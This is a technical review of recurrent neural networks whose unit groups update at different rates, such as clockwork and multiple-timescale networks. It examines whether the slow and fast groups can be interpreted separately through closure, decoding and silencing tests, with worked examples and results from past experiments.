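# Recurrent networks whose groups of units update at different rates, and whether the groups can be read separately

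## Networks whose parts run at different speeds, and what reading one part would mean

A recurrent neural network takes in a sequence one element at a time and keeps an internal state from one element to the next. Engineers use such networks for speech, text, music and control, where the right output depends on what came earlier. In most of them, every unit updates in the same way at every step. A smaller family divides the units into groups, each with its own fixed speed, so that one group follows the input closely while another changes over tens or hundreds of steps. This design suggests that the fast group handles detail, the slow group handles context, and the network can be understood by studying each group separately. Whether that is right depends on how the groups connect and on what counts as studying a group separately.

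### The recurrent update and the trouble with long memory

The state is a list of numbers, one for each hidden unit (a unit that is neither an input nor an output). Write x(t) for the state at time step t and u(t) for the external input. In the plain recurrent update, which Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2015), in *Gated Feedback Recurrent Neural Networks*, give in slightly different symbols, the network multiplies the state and the input by two tables of weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a squashing function φ such as the hyperbolic tangent:

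x(t+1) = φ(W x(t) + V u(t))

W holds the recurrent weights. The entry in row i and column j sets how strongly unit j affects unit i one step later. The same W and V apply at every step, and training adjusts them. Only the state carries information forward, so anything from step 1 that the network uses at step 100 must be preserved through 99 passes through W and φ.

Training has to follow the same chain backwards. To correct a weight, the training procedure works out how an error at a late step depends on the state at an early one, and by the chain rule that dependence is a product with one factor per step. Suppose there is a single unit and each factor is 0.9. After 10 steps the product is 0.35; after 100 steps it is about 0.00003, and the early event has almost no say in how the weights change. This is the vanishing gradient. (Factors above 1 make the product explode instead.)

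In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* (1995), El Hihi and Bengio explained why it is hard to stop the error signal from fading by keeping the factors close to 1. A network that stores something reliably despite noise must sit near a stable state, one it returns to after a small push, and near such a state the factors are below 1. The condition that makes a memory robust therefore also makes the error signal fade. *Sequence Modeling*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, cites experiments from 1994 in which the chance of successfully training a plain network fell rapidly to zero for sequences of only 10 or 20 steps.

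### Two ways to make a group slow

El Hihi and Bengio attributed the difficulty of learning long-term dependencies to having too many transformations between early and late states. They proposed adding paths with fewer transformations by having some state variables work on a coarser timescale, either changing less often or changing by less at each step.

A clocked group does the first. It has a clock period T, recomputes its state by the plain update on every T-th step, and holds the old values in between. A leaky group does the second. At each step it moves only a fraction 1/τ of the way towards what its inputs call for:

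x(t+1) = (1 − 1/τ) x(t) + (1/τ)(recurrent input + external input)

Here τ is the time constant. When τ = 1, the old-state term drops out, leaving an ordinary unit. A larger τ makes the unit slower. Versions differ in where they apply the squashing function, but this has little effect on the unit's speed.

A single unit with no recurrent weights and no squashing function shows how the two differ. The unit starts at zero, and its input switches from 0 to 1 at step 1 and stays there.

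| Time step | Input | Ordinary unit | Clocked unit, T = 4 | Leaky unit, τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |

If the input is shortened to a pulse of one step, the clocked unit's response depends on when the pulse comes. The unit misses a pulse at step 1, because the input is back at zero when the unit next recomputes. If the pulse comes at step 3, the unit jumps to 1 and stays there for four steps. The leaky unit rises to 0.25 in either case and then loses a quarter of what is left at every step. This difference affects what can be read from the slow group alone, because a clocked group samples its input and contains nothing of the latest input between ticks, while a leaky group averages its input and always contains a little of the latest.

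Both arrangements shorten the chain that training has to follow. A group with a period of 10 goes through 10 transformations in 100 steps, and ten factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.35. In a leaky unit with τ = 100, the part of the state that carries over contributes a factor of 0.99 per step, which leaves 0.37 after 100 steps.

The gated networks that later became standard, the long short-term memory and the gated recurrent unit, extend the idea of leaky units. Chung and colleagues describe the gated recurrent unit as a leaky unit with an adaptive time constant, which the network recomputes from its input and state as it runs. A network with fixed speeds lacks that flexibility, but an observer knows before training which units the designer made slow.

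### Slow units before 1996

Slow groups of units were first used to improve a network that composed music. The network in Mozer's *Induction of Multiscale Temporal Structure* (1992) learned the rules for notes within a phrase but not how phrases relate to each other. Mozer reduced the problem to a toy task in which a sequence begins with one of two trigger symbols, filler follows, and the network must then produce the same trigger again. With ten ordinary units, 36% of 25 training runs failed at a gap of four symbols, 92% at six, and all of them at eight. Mozer then made four of the ten units leaky. (Mozer's constant lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 − 1/τ, where τ is the time constant in steps; the values used correspond to a τ of 4 to 20.) Every run succeeded, and the network handled gaps of up to 25 symbols. But the time constant had to be chosen carefully, and the range of values that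 worked narrowed as the gap grew.

A second experiment bears more directly on what slow units do. Mozer built melodies on the pattern AABA, where the next note within a phrase follows from the one before, but the first note of a repeated phrase and the end of the tune require a longer memory. Giving 5 of 35 units a time constant of 5 steps raised accuracy on the long-memory items from 58.4% to 75.6%, while accuracy on the local items barely changed (97.3% to 96.7%). The five slow units may have held the global structure, but the experiment does not establish this. Mozer compared two separately trained networks and did not switch off the slow units in a trained one, so the thirty fast units could also have come to work differently.

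In *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, presented at the same 1991 conference, Schmidhuber made the update rate depend on the data. A lower network predicts its next input. When the prediction is wrong, the input and the time it occurred are passed to a higher network, which updates only then. Since predictable inputs add no information, nothing is lost, and the higher network receives a much shorter sequence. It updates more often when the input is less predictable. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Complex, Extended Sequences Using the Principle of History Compression*, described two forms of the idea, a stack of many such networks and a pair.

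In the pair, the lower network also learns to predict the state of the higher one. As its predictions improve, it passes fewer inputs up, and in the ideal case the higher network is no longer needed. On a task with 20 steps between the relevant events, conventional training showed no improvement after more than a million sequences, while most runs of the pair needed fewer than 5,000. Some of the lower network's units had learned to bridge the 20 steps through strong connections to themselves. The slow network's job had moved into the network that updates at every step, an early sign that a network's speed may not indicate its function.

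El Hihi and Bengio then explicitly split the hidden units of one network by timescale, using delays and subsampling, and compared versions with one, two, three, four and six timescales. In their first task, only the first three steps of a sequence determined which of two classes it belonged to; the rest, up to a total length of 100, was noise. Networks with more timescales made fewer errors. The same was true in a second task, although they had generated its data with a four-timescale network of the same kind, which favored the design. They measured error on the task and did not examine what the slow units had come to represent.

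### Three tests of whether a group can be read separately

A group is closed if its next state depends only on its own present state and the external input. In a network with a fast and a slow group, the slow group is closed exactly when all the weights from the fast group to the slow group are zero, which one can check without running the network. A closed group will pass through the same states even if the rest of the network is deleted. However, if the network's output becomes its next input, as in a network that composes music, the other groups still affect the closed group through that input. Closure also applies only to the running network. During training, error signals travel backwards along the connections from the slow group to the fast group, so the fast group still influences the slow group's weights.

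Decoding tests whether a group's activity carries a task variable that the other groups do not carry. The usual procedure is to freeze the trained network, record the group, and train a small separate classifier to predict the variable from the recording. The comparison with other groups matters as much as the score. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, studied two recurrent modules that each received an image of one handwritten digit. For each module, they took the difference between its score on its own digit and its score on the other module's digit, then divided by the sum of the two scores. The result is 0.5 if a module's own digit can be decoded 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time, but zero if both can be decoded 90% of the time.

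When they retrained the whole layer between a module and its output, decoding worked very well even if the module's recurrent weights were random and untrained, because the module's state still contained so much of the original image. To measure what the module had computed, they had to pass its output through a bottleneck of five neurons.

Silencing a group tests what the network uses it for. The experimenter sets the group's activity to zero, or to some other fixed value, and sees what the network then gets wrong. The group passes the test if one function suffers and the rest do not. Neuropsychologists have long drawn the same inference from brain injuries. They especially value the double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs the first function and spares the second, while damage to another part does the reverse. Even a double dissociation does not prove that the parts are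 separable. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites work in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks that have no separable components.

A group can easily pass one test and fail another. If a closed slow group receives the same input as the fast group and ends up holding the same information, it passes closure but fails decoding. A slow group may also be the only one that carries the topic of a sentence, but keep it only because the fast group keeps sending it back. In that case decoding succeeds and closure fails. Silencing a group does no harm if the output never uses the variable it carries. But silencing a group whose activity never changes, and which therefore carries no variable, can severely disrupt the network if the other units have come to rely on its constant input.

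Béna and Goodman controlled the number of connections between two modules, so they could measure how far wiring alone moves a network towards separate functions. The task was to report one of two digits, depending on whether both were odd or both even, so the modules had to exchange only a single bit. With 100 units per module, the decoding and correlation measures of specialization began to rise only when fewer than about 1% of the possible cross-connections were present. A third measure, based on which weights a sub-task needs, rose earlier, at around 11%. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) confirmed the pattern with smaller modules and with a silencing test. It also tracked specialization step by step and found that it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate at high bandwidth, so how specialized a module appears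 can depend on when it is measured. Both modules ran at the same speed, so the results don't show whether a difference in speed would have kept their functions separate. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also warns that architectural separation does not guarantee meaningful roles, and uses competition between modules during training to produce them.

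### Correlation without connection

One tempting shortcut is to record two groups and see whether their activity is correlated. If it is, surely they interact? Not necessarily. Take two leaky units with time constants τ₁ and τ₂ and no connection of any kind between them, and feed both the same stream of independent random numbers. Each unit's state is a weighted sum of past inputs, with weights that fade by a factor a = 1 − 1/τ per step. The two sums overlap, and the correlation between the units works out as

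√((1 − a₁²)(1 − a₂²)) / (1 − a₁a₂)

The correlation between the two units is exactly 1 when their time constants are equal. For τ₁ = 2 and τ₂ = 10 it is 0.69, so each unit accounts for nearly half of the other's variance. The correlation falls as the time constants move further apart, to 0.24 for 2 and 100, but it never reaches zero.

Neuroscientists often face this problem. *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate* describes a simulation in which one population of neurons drives two others that have different rhythms and no link between them. Fluctuations in the shared input appear in both, so the two can look connected. *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* adds that a measured connection may run through a third region that nobody recorded. In an artificial network, researchers can check whether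 two groups connect by inspecting the weights, without relying on correlations. Shared input still complicates decoding, because a variable that arrives with it will be readable in both groups even if they are not connected.

Shared input also affects what the groups learn. In the 2025 experiments, modules specialized much less when both received both digits than when each received only one. A strong correlation between the two digits prevented specialization even with separate inputs. In networks with several speeds, the groups often all receive the same input.

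### Three views

The first view is that one-way wiring separates the groups. In the network described in *A Clockwork RNN* (Koutník, Greff and colleagues, 2014), connections between groups run only from slower to faster ones, so the fast groups don't influence the slow ones. The second view is that different time constants are enough, since the groups in a multiple-timescale network take on different functions even though fast and slow units connect in both directions. The third view is that two-way coupling mixes the groups, so the speed of a unit's activity and the function it serves are both properties of the whole network.

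## The view that one-way wiring separates the groups

Anyone who knows the wiring of a clockwork network can tell which of its groups run independently of the rest, without training the network or recording from it. Koutník and colleagues split the hidden layer's n units into g groups of k. Group i, counting from fastest to slowest, has clock period Tᵢ. The periods may be any whole numbers, but they double them from one group to the next, so that Tᵢ = 2^(i−1). Every unit connects to every other unit in its group, and connections between groups run only from slower groups to faster ones.

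### The update rule

At time step t, the network recomputes group i if Tᵢ divides t and otherwise leaves it alone:

xᵢ(t) = φ( Σ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t−1) + Vᵢ u(t) ) if Tᵢ divides t

xᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t−1) otherwise

Here xᵢ is the state of group i, Wᵢⱼ is the k-by-k block of weights from group j to group i, and Vᵢ holds the group's input weights. The sum runs over group i and all slower groups, j = i, i+1, …, g. An update at step t uses the input from step t but the hidden states from step t−1, so a change in one group takes a step to reach another.

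Because the periods double from one group to the next, all the faster groups update whenever a slow group does. A step number divisible by 4, for example, is also divisible by 2 and 1. The network recomputes groups 1 and 2 at step 6, and groups 1 to 4 at step 8. The output layer reads the whole hidden state at every step, including the old values in groups that did not update.

For three groups, the recurrent matrix looks like this:

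| | from group 1 (fastest) | from group 2 | from group 3 (slowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| to group 1 | W₁₁ | W₁₂ | W₁₃ |
| to group 2 | 0 | W₂₂ | W₂₃ |
| to group 3 | 0 | 0 | W₃₃ |

A matrix with this shape is block-upper-triangular, so every block below the diagonal is zero. This means that slower groups receive no input from faster ones. Koutník and colleagues state this in the conference version of the paper, and Chung and colleagues describe the wiring in the same way. The caption of the paper's architecture diagram is easy to misread because it describes units in a faster group as "connected to" units in a slower one, which could mean a connection from fast to slow.

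The zeros reduce the number of recurrent weights. Group i receives connections from g − i + 1 groups, including itself, with k² weights from each. The total is n²/2 + nk/2 recurrent weights, compared with n² in a plain network of the same size. The ratio is (g + 1)/(2g), which is 57% for seven groups and approaches one half as g grows.

The clocks further reduce computation, since a group with period 64 uses its weights on only one step in 64. With doubling periods, the average number of recurrent multiplications per step stays below 2nk. A plain network needs n², or g times nk, so the recurrent part runs at least g/2 times faster. After including the input weights and the work done for each unit, Koutník and colleagues guarantee a speed-up of at least g/4 for the whole network, or 1.75 for seven groups. They call this bound conservative.

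Training runs the same schedule in reverse. A group that updated at step t passes its error back through φ and its incoming weights. An idle group's error moves back one step unchanged and is added to any error that arrives there. This copying shortens the chain that training follows.

### Why a change in a fast group never reaches a slower one

The Jacobian, J(t), describes how a small change in each unit at step t − 1 affects every unit at step t. It splits into blocks in the same way as the weight matrix. If group i updates at step t, block (i, j) is Wᵢⱼ with each row multiplied by the slope of φ at the corresponding unit. If group i is idle, it keeps its previous state, so block (i, i) is the identity matrix and the other blocks in that row are zero. He, Xin and Wipf (2017), in *From Bayesian Sparsity to Gated Recurrent Nets*, write the clockwork update with this identity block explicit.

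In both cases, block (i, j) is zero whenever group j is faster than group i. The Jacobian is therefore block-upper-triangular at every step, for every input and state.

The effect of a nudge over many steps is the product of the Jacobians along the way. If A and B are block-upper-triangular matrices, block (i, j) of their product is the sum of AᵢₘBₘⱼ over all groups m. Aᵢₘ is zero unless m ≥ i, and Bₘⱼ is zero unless m ≤ j, so every term is zero when j is smaller than i. The product is therefore also block-upper-triangular, as is the product of any number of such matrices. This means a nudge to a fast group has no effect on a slower group after any number of steps.

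The conclusion holds for changes of any size, not only the small ones that derivatives describe. Suppose the network runs twice on the same input, starting with the same states in group i and all slower groups but completely different states in the faster ones. The next states of group i and the slower groups depend only on things that are the same in both runs, so they are also the same, and the argument applies again at each later step.

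The slowest group is therefore closed. So is each set made up of a group and all slower ones, which gives g closed sets, each nested inside the next. If none of the permitted blocks happens to be zero, there are no others. (To predict a closed set one also needs the step number, since the schedule depends on it, but that information doesn't come from any other group.)

This proof doesn't depend on the clock periods. If every period is set to 1, the same groups stay closed. If the blocks below the diagonal are filled in, then in general only the whole network is closed, however slow its clocks. He et al., for example, compare the clockwork schedule to an algorithm with nested loops, where the outer variables update once for every K updates of the inner ones. The timing matches exactly, but their algorithm computes the outer variables from the results of the inner loop. Information therefore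 flows from fast to slow, and the outer loop can't be followed by itself.

### Three units, followed for eight steps

A small example network has three groups of one unit each: A with period 1, B with period 2 and C with period 4. All six permitted weights are 0.5, and there is no squashing function, so the arithmetic is easy to check. One run raises one unit's value by 1 just after step 0, and a second run does not. Both runs receive the same input, so it cancels out when they are compared.

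| Step | Push A: change in A | change in B | change in C | Push C: change in A | change in B | change in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 1.125 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 | 1.313 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 | 1.281 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 1.266 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
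| 7 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 | 1.195 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 1.160 | 0.563 | 0.250 |

The push to A halves at every step and stays in A. The push to C reaches A at step 1 and B at step 2, when B first updates. Restoring the squashing function would change the other numbers but not the zeros in the columns for B and C.

One-way wiring lets slow groups influence fast ones, even though it blocks influence in the other direction. The right half of the table shows the effect on A. When A runs by itself, the effect of a push fades within a few steps. When C drives A, A is still displaced by 1.16 at step 8, only 12% less than at step 4. A recording of A would therefore contain slow activity that A's own weight and clock can't explain.

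### Where the closure stops

The fast groups are not closed. Predicting the next state of group 1 requires the states of all g groups. A researcher can still start with the slowest group and work towards the fastest, treating the activity of the groups already studied as known input to the next. This is easier than analyzing the whole network at once, but the explanation of the fastest group still has to include all the others.

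The output also depends on every group, because the output layer takes input from all of them. If an experimenter sets a fast group to zero, the slower groups are unaffected, so any new mistakes must come from the loss of that group's activity or from the effect of that loss on still faster groups. But silencing the slowest group removes its direct contribution to the output and also changes the input to every other group, possibly pushing them into states that never occurred in training. If the network then fails, the experimenter can't immediately tell which of the two changes caused it.

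Training undoes part of the separation because error flows back from fast groups into slow ones. In the example, if A has an error of 1 at step 8, reading the table backwards shows that 1.16 reaches C at step 0 and 0.004 reaches A, nearly 300 times as much at the slow unit. What C learns to store therefore depends heavily on A's error eight steps later, and explaining why C stores one thing and not another requires looking at the fast groups it trained with. The same slow group might well store something else if it were trained alongside different fast groups.

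Forbidding connections from fast to slow may also limit what a network can compute. In *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, Knorozova and Ronca (2023) studied networks in which units may connect to themselves but no path leads from a unit through others and back again. The three-unit example has this shape. They showed that when such networks use tanh or sign units with positive recurrent weights, the only regular languages they can recognize are the star-free ones. (A regular language is a set of sequences that a machine with finite memory can recognize.) These networks therefore cannot check whether a sequence of any length contains an odd or an even number of 1s. It is unclear how much of this carries over to clockwork networks, because their groups usually contain several fully connected units, which form loops, and the clock supplies a kind of counting that the networks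 in the proof lack.

### What a slow clock takes in

A slow group receives nothing from the faster groups, so all its information about the outside world has to come from the input at the steps when it updates. In their speech experiment, Koutník and colleagues gave the network one frame of sound data every 10 milliseconds and used periods from 1 to 64. A one-second word has 100 frames, so the seven groups update 100, 50, 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1 times, counting from step 1.

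The slowest group runs once, at 0.64 seconds. All hidden states start at zero, so at that one update the group has no history to draw on, and its new state depends on frame 64 and nothing else. It then holds that snapshot until the word ends. If the word is shorter than 0.64 seconds, the group never leaves zero. (If the count starts at 0, the group also reads the very first frame, which makes two out of 100.)

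Koutník and colleagues give the usual description of the division of labor, in which the slow groups process and retain long-term information without being distracted by the fast ones. The one-way wiring does stop the fast groups from affecting the slow ones. But fast changes in the input can still affect the slow groups, because a clocked group does not smooth its input, and this is hard to square with the idea that they process long-term information. If the input alternates between +1 and −1 at every step, a group with an even period reads the same value each time, so it receives the fastest possible fluctuation as a constant. Noise gets through too. Averaging 64 frames with independent noise would cut the noise by a factor of eight, while a group that reads one frame in 64 takes in that frame's noise at full strength.

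Koutník and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that a slow module can miss inputs that arrive while it is idle. They suggest remedies such as running several slow modules that update at staggered times, or giving a slow module the average of recent inputs.

The same problem makes a slow group's content depend on when the input starts. Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Human Identity from Motion Patterns*, tested this on 200 sequences from phone motion sensors, using three kinds of network, each with eight hidden units and random weights. The clockwork version had eight groups with periods from 1 to 128. They fed each sequence in 128 times, delaying it by one more step each time, then realigned the resulting hidden activity and overlaid the curves. The curves overlapped almost everywhere for a plain recurrent network but spread widely for the clockwork network.

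Since the weights were random, the effect comes from the clocks, not from learning. As a result, a classifier trained to decode a word from the slow group may fail when the same word starts five frames later, even though the group is closed and the rest of the network has not affected it. Neverova and colleagues avoided this problem in their design by running staggered copies of each slow group.

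### The experiments of 2014 and what they measured

Koutník and colleagues compared the clockwork network with a plain recurrent network and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, keeping the number of trainable weights about equal. For the first two tasks, they trained each configuration 100 times from different random starting weights.

The first task was to reproduce a piece of music about 7 milliseconds long, stored as 320 numbers. The network received no input and had to generate the sequence from its weights alone. The experiment used five such sequences and four network sizes, from 100 to 1,000 weights. The clockwork network had nine groups with periods from 1 to 256. At the largest size, the normalized mean squared error was 0.007 for the clockwork network, 0.04 for the LSTM and 0.46 for the plain network. The plain network tended to learn the first few steps and then produce the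 average of the rest, and the LSTM's output looked like a smoothed version of the target. The smallest clockwork network did about as well as the second-largest LSTM.

The group with period 256 updates once in 320 steps, or twice if the count starts at 0. It receives no input and no signals from other groups, so its activity is a set of constant values that change at step 256. The group is as closed as it can be and can be described completely in a sentence, but it does very little. The clocks probably help in this task simply by marking the passage of time, which is useful to a network that has to produce a fixed sequence and which the other two designs have to learn to do.

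The second task was to classify a recording of one spoken word as one of 25 words. The words came from TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech, in five sets with shared endings, such as *making*, *walking*, *cooking*, *looking* and *working*. To distinguish words within a set, the network had to retain information from the start of the word. Seven speakers recorded each word, five for training and two for testing. The largest clockwork networks misclassified 16.8% of the words on average, compared with 34.2% for the LSTM and 66.8% for the plain network. These differences are large compared with the variation between runs (3.5 to 5.6 percentage points), but the test set had only 50 recordings, so each one accounts for two percentage points of the error rate.

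The conference paper added a third task, online handwriting recognition, which had far more data, with 5,364 lines for training and 3,859 for testing. The network received pen coordinates over time and had to output the text. This time the LSTM performed best at every size.

| Number of weights | Plain network | LSTM | Clockwork network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 34.2% | 67.2% |
| 50,000 | 43.4% | 21.4% | 46.5% |
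| 100,000 | 47.5% | 19.2% | 39.5% |

The figures are the share of characters the network got wrong, averaged over at most three runs because Koutník and colleagues left out runs that got stuck early in training. They state in the abstract that the clockwork network outperforms plain networks on handwriting, but it does so only at the largest of the three sizes. They suggest that a small clockwork network has too few fast units for a task with so much short-range structure. They also suspect that precise timing matters in handwriting (a writer may go back to dot an *i* after finishing the word) and that doubling periods are too rigid to capture it.

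In later comparisons, the clockwork network performed about as well as the LSTM. Neverova and colleagues trained networks to recognize which of 587 phones a motion recording came from, and counted an answer as correct if the right phone was among the network's top 5% of guesses. The clockwork network scored 68.8%, the LSTM 68.9% and the plain network 64.6%, each with about two million weights. On a gesture recognition task, the clockwork network scored 92.4%, a larger LSTM 91.9% and the plain network 91.8%.

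These experiments measured the error of the whole network, and none tested what individual groups represent. Nobody tried to decode the beginning of a word from the slow groups of the speech network, or silenced those groups to see whether the network began to confuse *making* with *walking*. Koutník and colleagues put an analysis of the network's internal dynamics first on their list of future work. They describe slow groups as holding context and fast groups as handling detail, but they infer this from the design. The scores are consistent with that description, but they would also be consistent with slow groups serving mainly as timers, or with an advantage from having more units for the same number of weights (102 against 84 in the largest plain speech network).

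### When the important moment is not on the schedule

A fixed clock seems a poor fit for events that can happen at any time. Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021), in *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, tested this with a clockwork network whose three groups had periods 1, 4 and 8. In their simulation, an agent moves around a room. If it gets close enough to a computer, its movements also start to steer a robot in another room. The network receives the starting positions and a list of the agent's actions, and has to predict where the agent and the robot will be over 50 steps. The positions alone do not show whether the agent controls the robot, so the network has to remember whether it does.

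During training, the agent's actions were random but grew steadily larger over the 50 steps. Gumbsch and colleagues then tested each network on new sequences of the same kind and on sequences in which the size of the actions did not depend on time.

| Network | Error, same kind of sequences | Error, no link between action size and time |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwork (periods 1, 4, 8) | 0.00056 | 0.0331 |
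| Plain recurrent network | 0.00064 | 0.0062 |
| Gated recurrent unit | 0.00030 | 0.0118 |
| LSTM | 0.00018 | 0.0173 |
| GateL0RD (their own design) | 0.00015 | 0.0011 |

The clockwork network had by far the highest error on the unfamiliar sequences, more than five times that of the plain network. (GateL0RD, the design that did best, learns when to change its state and pays a penalty for every change.)

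The more direct explanation for the clockwork network's poor result in the second test is that it had learned to rely on the link between action size and time, which that test changed. It may have learned this because its clocks make it easy to keep track of the step number. Gumbsch and colleagues had expected that fixed clocks could not cope with irregular events, but the agent could gain control at different times in the familiar sequences too, and there the clockwork network did slightly better than the plain one. The timing of events may still have played a part. Small early actions keep the agent from getting far, so control probably came late in most training sequences and earlier in many of the unfamiliar ones. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. Gumbsch and colleagues also had to train the clockwork network for longer than the others before it converged, which may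 have made it fit the training data too closely.

The task does show a drawback of one-way wiring. If the agent reaches the computer at step 17, only the group with period 1 updates at that step. The group with period 4 next updates at step 20 and the group with period 8 at step 24, when the agent may already have walked away. In a network with two-way coupling, the fast group could store the event for a few steps and then pass it to a slow group. A clockwork network has no connections from fast groups to slow ones. In this test, however, the network's predicted positions became its next inputs, so a fast group that correctly predicted the robot's first movement could pass that information to the slow groups through the input. Without such a loop, the fast group has to store the event by itself for as long as the task requires.

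## The view that different time constants separate the groups

Yamashita and Tani (2008) argued in *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model* that groups of fast and slow units take on different functions because they change at different rates. Unlike a clockwork network, which protects its slow groups by omitting every connection from fast to slow, their network lets fast and slow units influence each other at every step.

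Yamashita and Tani were motivated partly by the brain. The areas of the cortex that control movement appear to form a hierarchy, in which one area organizes sequences of actions, another single actions, and a third the forces in the muscles. But anatomists have found that these areas connect to each other in both directions, and that most of them also send signals straight to the spinal cord. If the wiring is not clearly hierarchical, something else must keep the functions separate, and Yamashita and Tani proposed that differences in the speed of neural activity could do this.

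### Why they avoided separate modules

Earlier models of skilled movement gave each basic movement, or primitive, its own small network. Reaching for a cup would be one primitive and lifting it another. A higher network selected which small network controlled the body at each moment. These models are easy to read because each small network stands for one movement.

Yamashita and Tani objected that this separation hinders learning. Two reaches to slightly different places should go to the same module, so that it learns to reach in general, but two movements that begin alike and then diverge should go to different modules, so that the higher network can distinguish them. When a robot has to learn many overlapping movements, these demands conflict and the modules compete. In an earlier experiment, adding modules did not increase the number of movements such a model could learn. The experimenter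 also had to train the two levels separately, with hand-picked subgoals.

In their own network, all the primitives share the same fast units. The separation they claimed is therefore between producing movements and ordering them. No one could identify separate units for lifting, because the same units also take part in sliding and clapping.

### Fast and slow units that drive each other

The network has 180 units and controls a small humanoid robot, about 50 cm tall, standing in front of a workbench. At each step it receives eight joint angles from the arms and two numbers that give the direction of an object. A separately trained map spreads these ten numbers over 100 input-output units, 64 for the joints and 36 for vision. The network predicts the next joint angles and the next view of the object, and the robot uses the predicted angles as its next target posture.

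The remaining 80 units are hidden. Sixty are fast, with a time constant of 5 steps (0.75 seconds), and twenty are slow, with a time constant of 70 steps (10.5 seconds). The input-output units have a time constant of 2 steps. Each step lasts 150 milliseconds, and all 180 units follow the leaky update.

Yamashita and Tani ruled out two kinds of connection. Joint units and vision units have no direct links to each other, and the slow group has no direct links to the input-output units in either direction. The number of weights in each block follows from these rules:

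| | from input-output units | from fast group | from slow group |
|---|---|---|---|
| to input-output units | 5,392 | 6,000 | 0 |
| to fast group | 6,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| to slow group | 0 | 1,200 | 400 |

A clockwork network would have no weights from the fast group to the slow group. This network has 1,200, so neither group is closed, and the smallest closed set contains both.

The long time constant does weaken the influence of fast changes. If the input to a single leaky unit without recurrent weights swings up and down once every 15 steps, a little over two seconds, the unit's state swings by 47% as much as its input when τ = 5, but by only 3.5% as much when τ = 70. With a steady input, either unit eventually settles at the full value. The slow group therefore filters out rapid variation in what it receives from the fast group, but anything that stays the same for long enough can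 still get through.

### Five behaviors from one set of weights

The robot had to learn five behaviors with a 9 cm cube: lift it up and down three times, move it left and right three times, move it backward and forward three times, touch it with one hand, and clap three times without touching it. Each behavior began and ended in the same home position. For the first four, the cube could be in any of five places.

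An experimenter recorded examples by guiding the robot's hands through each behavior. Training then adjusted the weights over 5,000 rounds to reduce the difference between the recorded sequences and the network's predictions. The robot was idle during this stage. The network's input was mostly its own predictions, with a small share of the correct values mixed in to keep it close to the recorded sequences.

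All five behaviors start from the same posture, so the posture doesn't determine which one the network should perform. Yamashita and Tani specified the behavior by setting the twenty slow units, before each run, to a starting state chosen for that behavior, regardless of where the cube was. They spread these starting states as far apart as possible. The fast and input-output units always started from the same values, so only the slow group's starting state specified the goal.

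They trained five networks from different random weights and tested each on the robot in 21 cases, made up of four behaviors at five positions and clapping at one. Four networks succeeded in every case. The fifth succeeded in 95.24% of cases, which corresponds to one failure, so the mean was 99.05%. The criteria were fairly strict. To pass the lifting test, for instance, the robot had to raise the cube to 6 cm three times without dropping it, then return to the home position.

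This success shows that a network with two-way coupling can learn the task without a module for each movement, but it does not establish what each group contributes.

### What the activity of each group looked like

Recordings from the running network gave the first evidence of a division between the fast and slow units. While the robot lifted the cube three times, the fast units went through the same pattern three times. The slow units changed gradually without repeating, and their changes seemed to trigger the switch from one movement to the next.

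Yamashita and Tani then compared runs with the cube in different places. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the units' activity varied most, and plotted the activity along two of these directions as a curve for each run. For the fast group, a repeated movement appeared as a closed loop that kept its shape but shifted as the cube's position changed. For the slow group, the curves for one behavior stayed almost the same wherever the cube was. They concluded that the fast group represents movements in a form that adapts to the cube's position, while the slow group represents the order of movements and is nearly independent of position.

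The filtering effect of a large time constant can't fully explain this result. The cube's starting position affects the input throughout a run, so a slow unit could pick it up through the fast units. If position is missing from the slow group, training must have arranged the weights to keep it out, perhaps because the starting states were the same for every position.

Yamashita and Tani's plots do not settle whether the slow units lack information about the cube's position. The first three components each accounted for only about 15% of the variance. They plotted the first and third because these were easiest to understand visually, so the plots omit about 70% of the variance. They did not train a classifier to predict the cube's position from the slow units, which would have been a direct test.

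The decoding test also requires that one group carry information the other does not. The position of the cube appears to meet this requirement, since in the plots it clearly shifts the fast group's curves and barely moves the slow group's. The identity of the behavior does not meet it, because each behavior left its own pattern in both groups, so an observer could probably have told lifting from sliding by looking at either group.

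### New sequences from old movements

If the fast group stores the movements and the slow group their order, changing only the slow group's activity should produce a new order. Yamashita and Tani tested this with two new sequences. In one, the robot lifted the cube three times and then, without returning to its home position, moved it left and right three times. In the other, it moved the cube backward and forward three times and then touched it with one hand. They gave the slow units new starting states and retrained only what they called the connections of the slow units.

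The robot performed both sequences perfectly at every position of the cube. The fast group's activity during the left-right movement was almost identical to what it had been before retraining.

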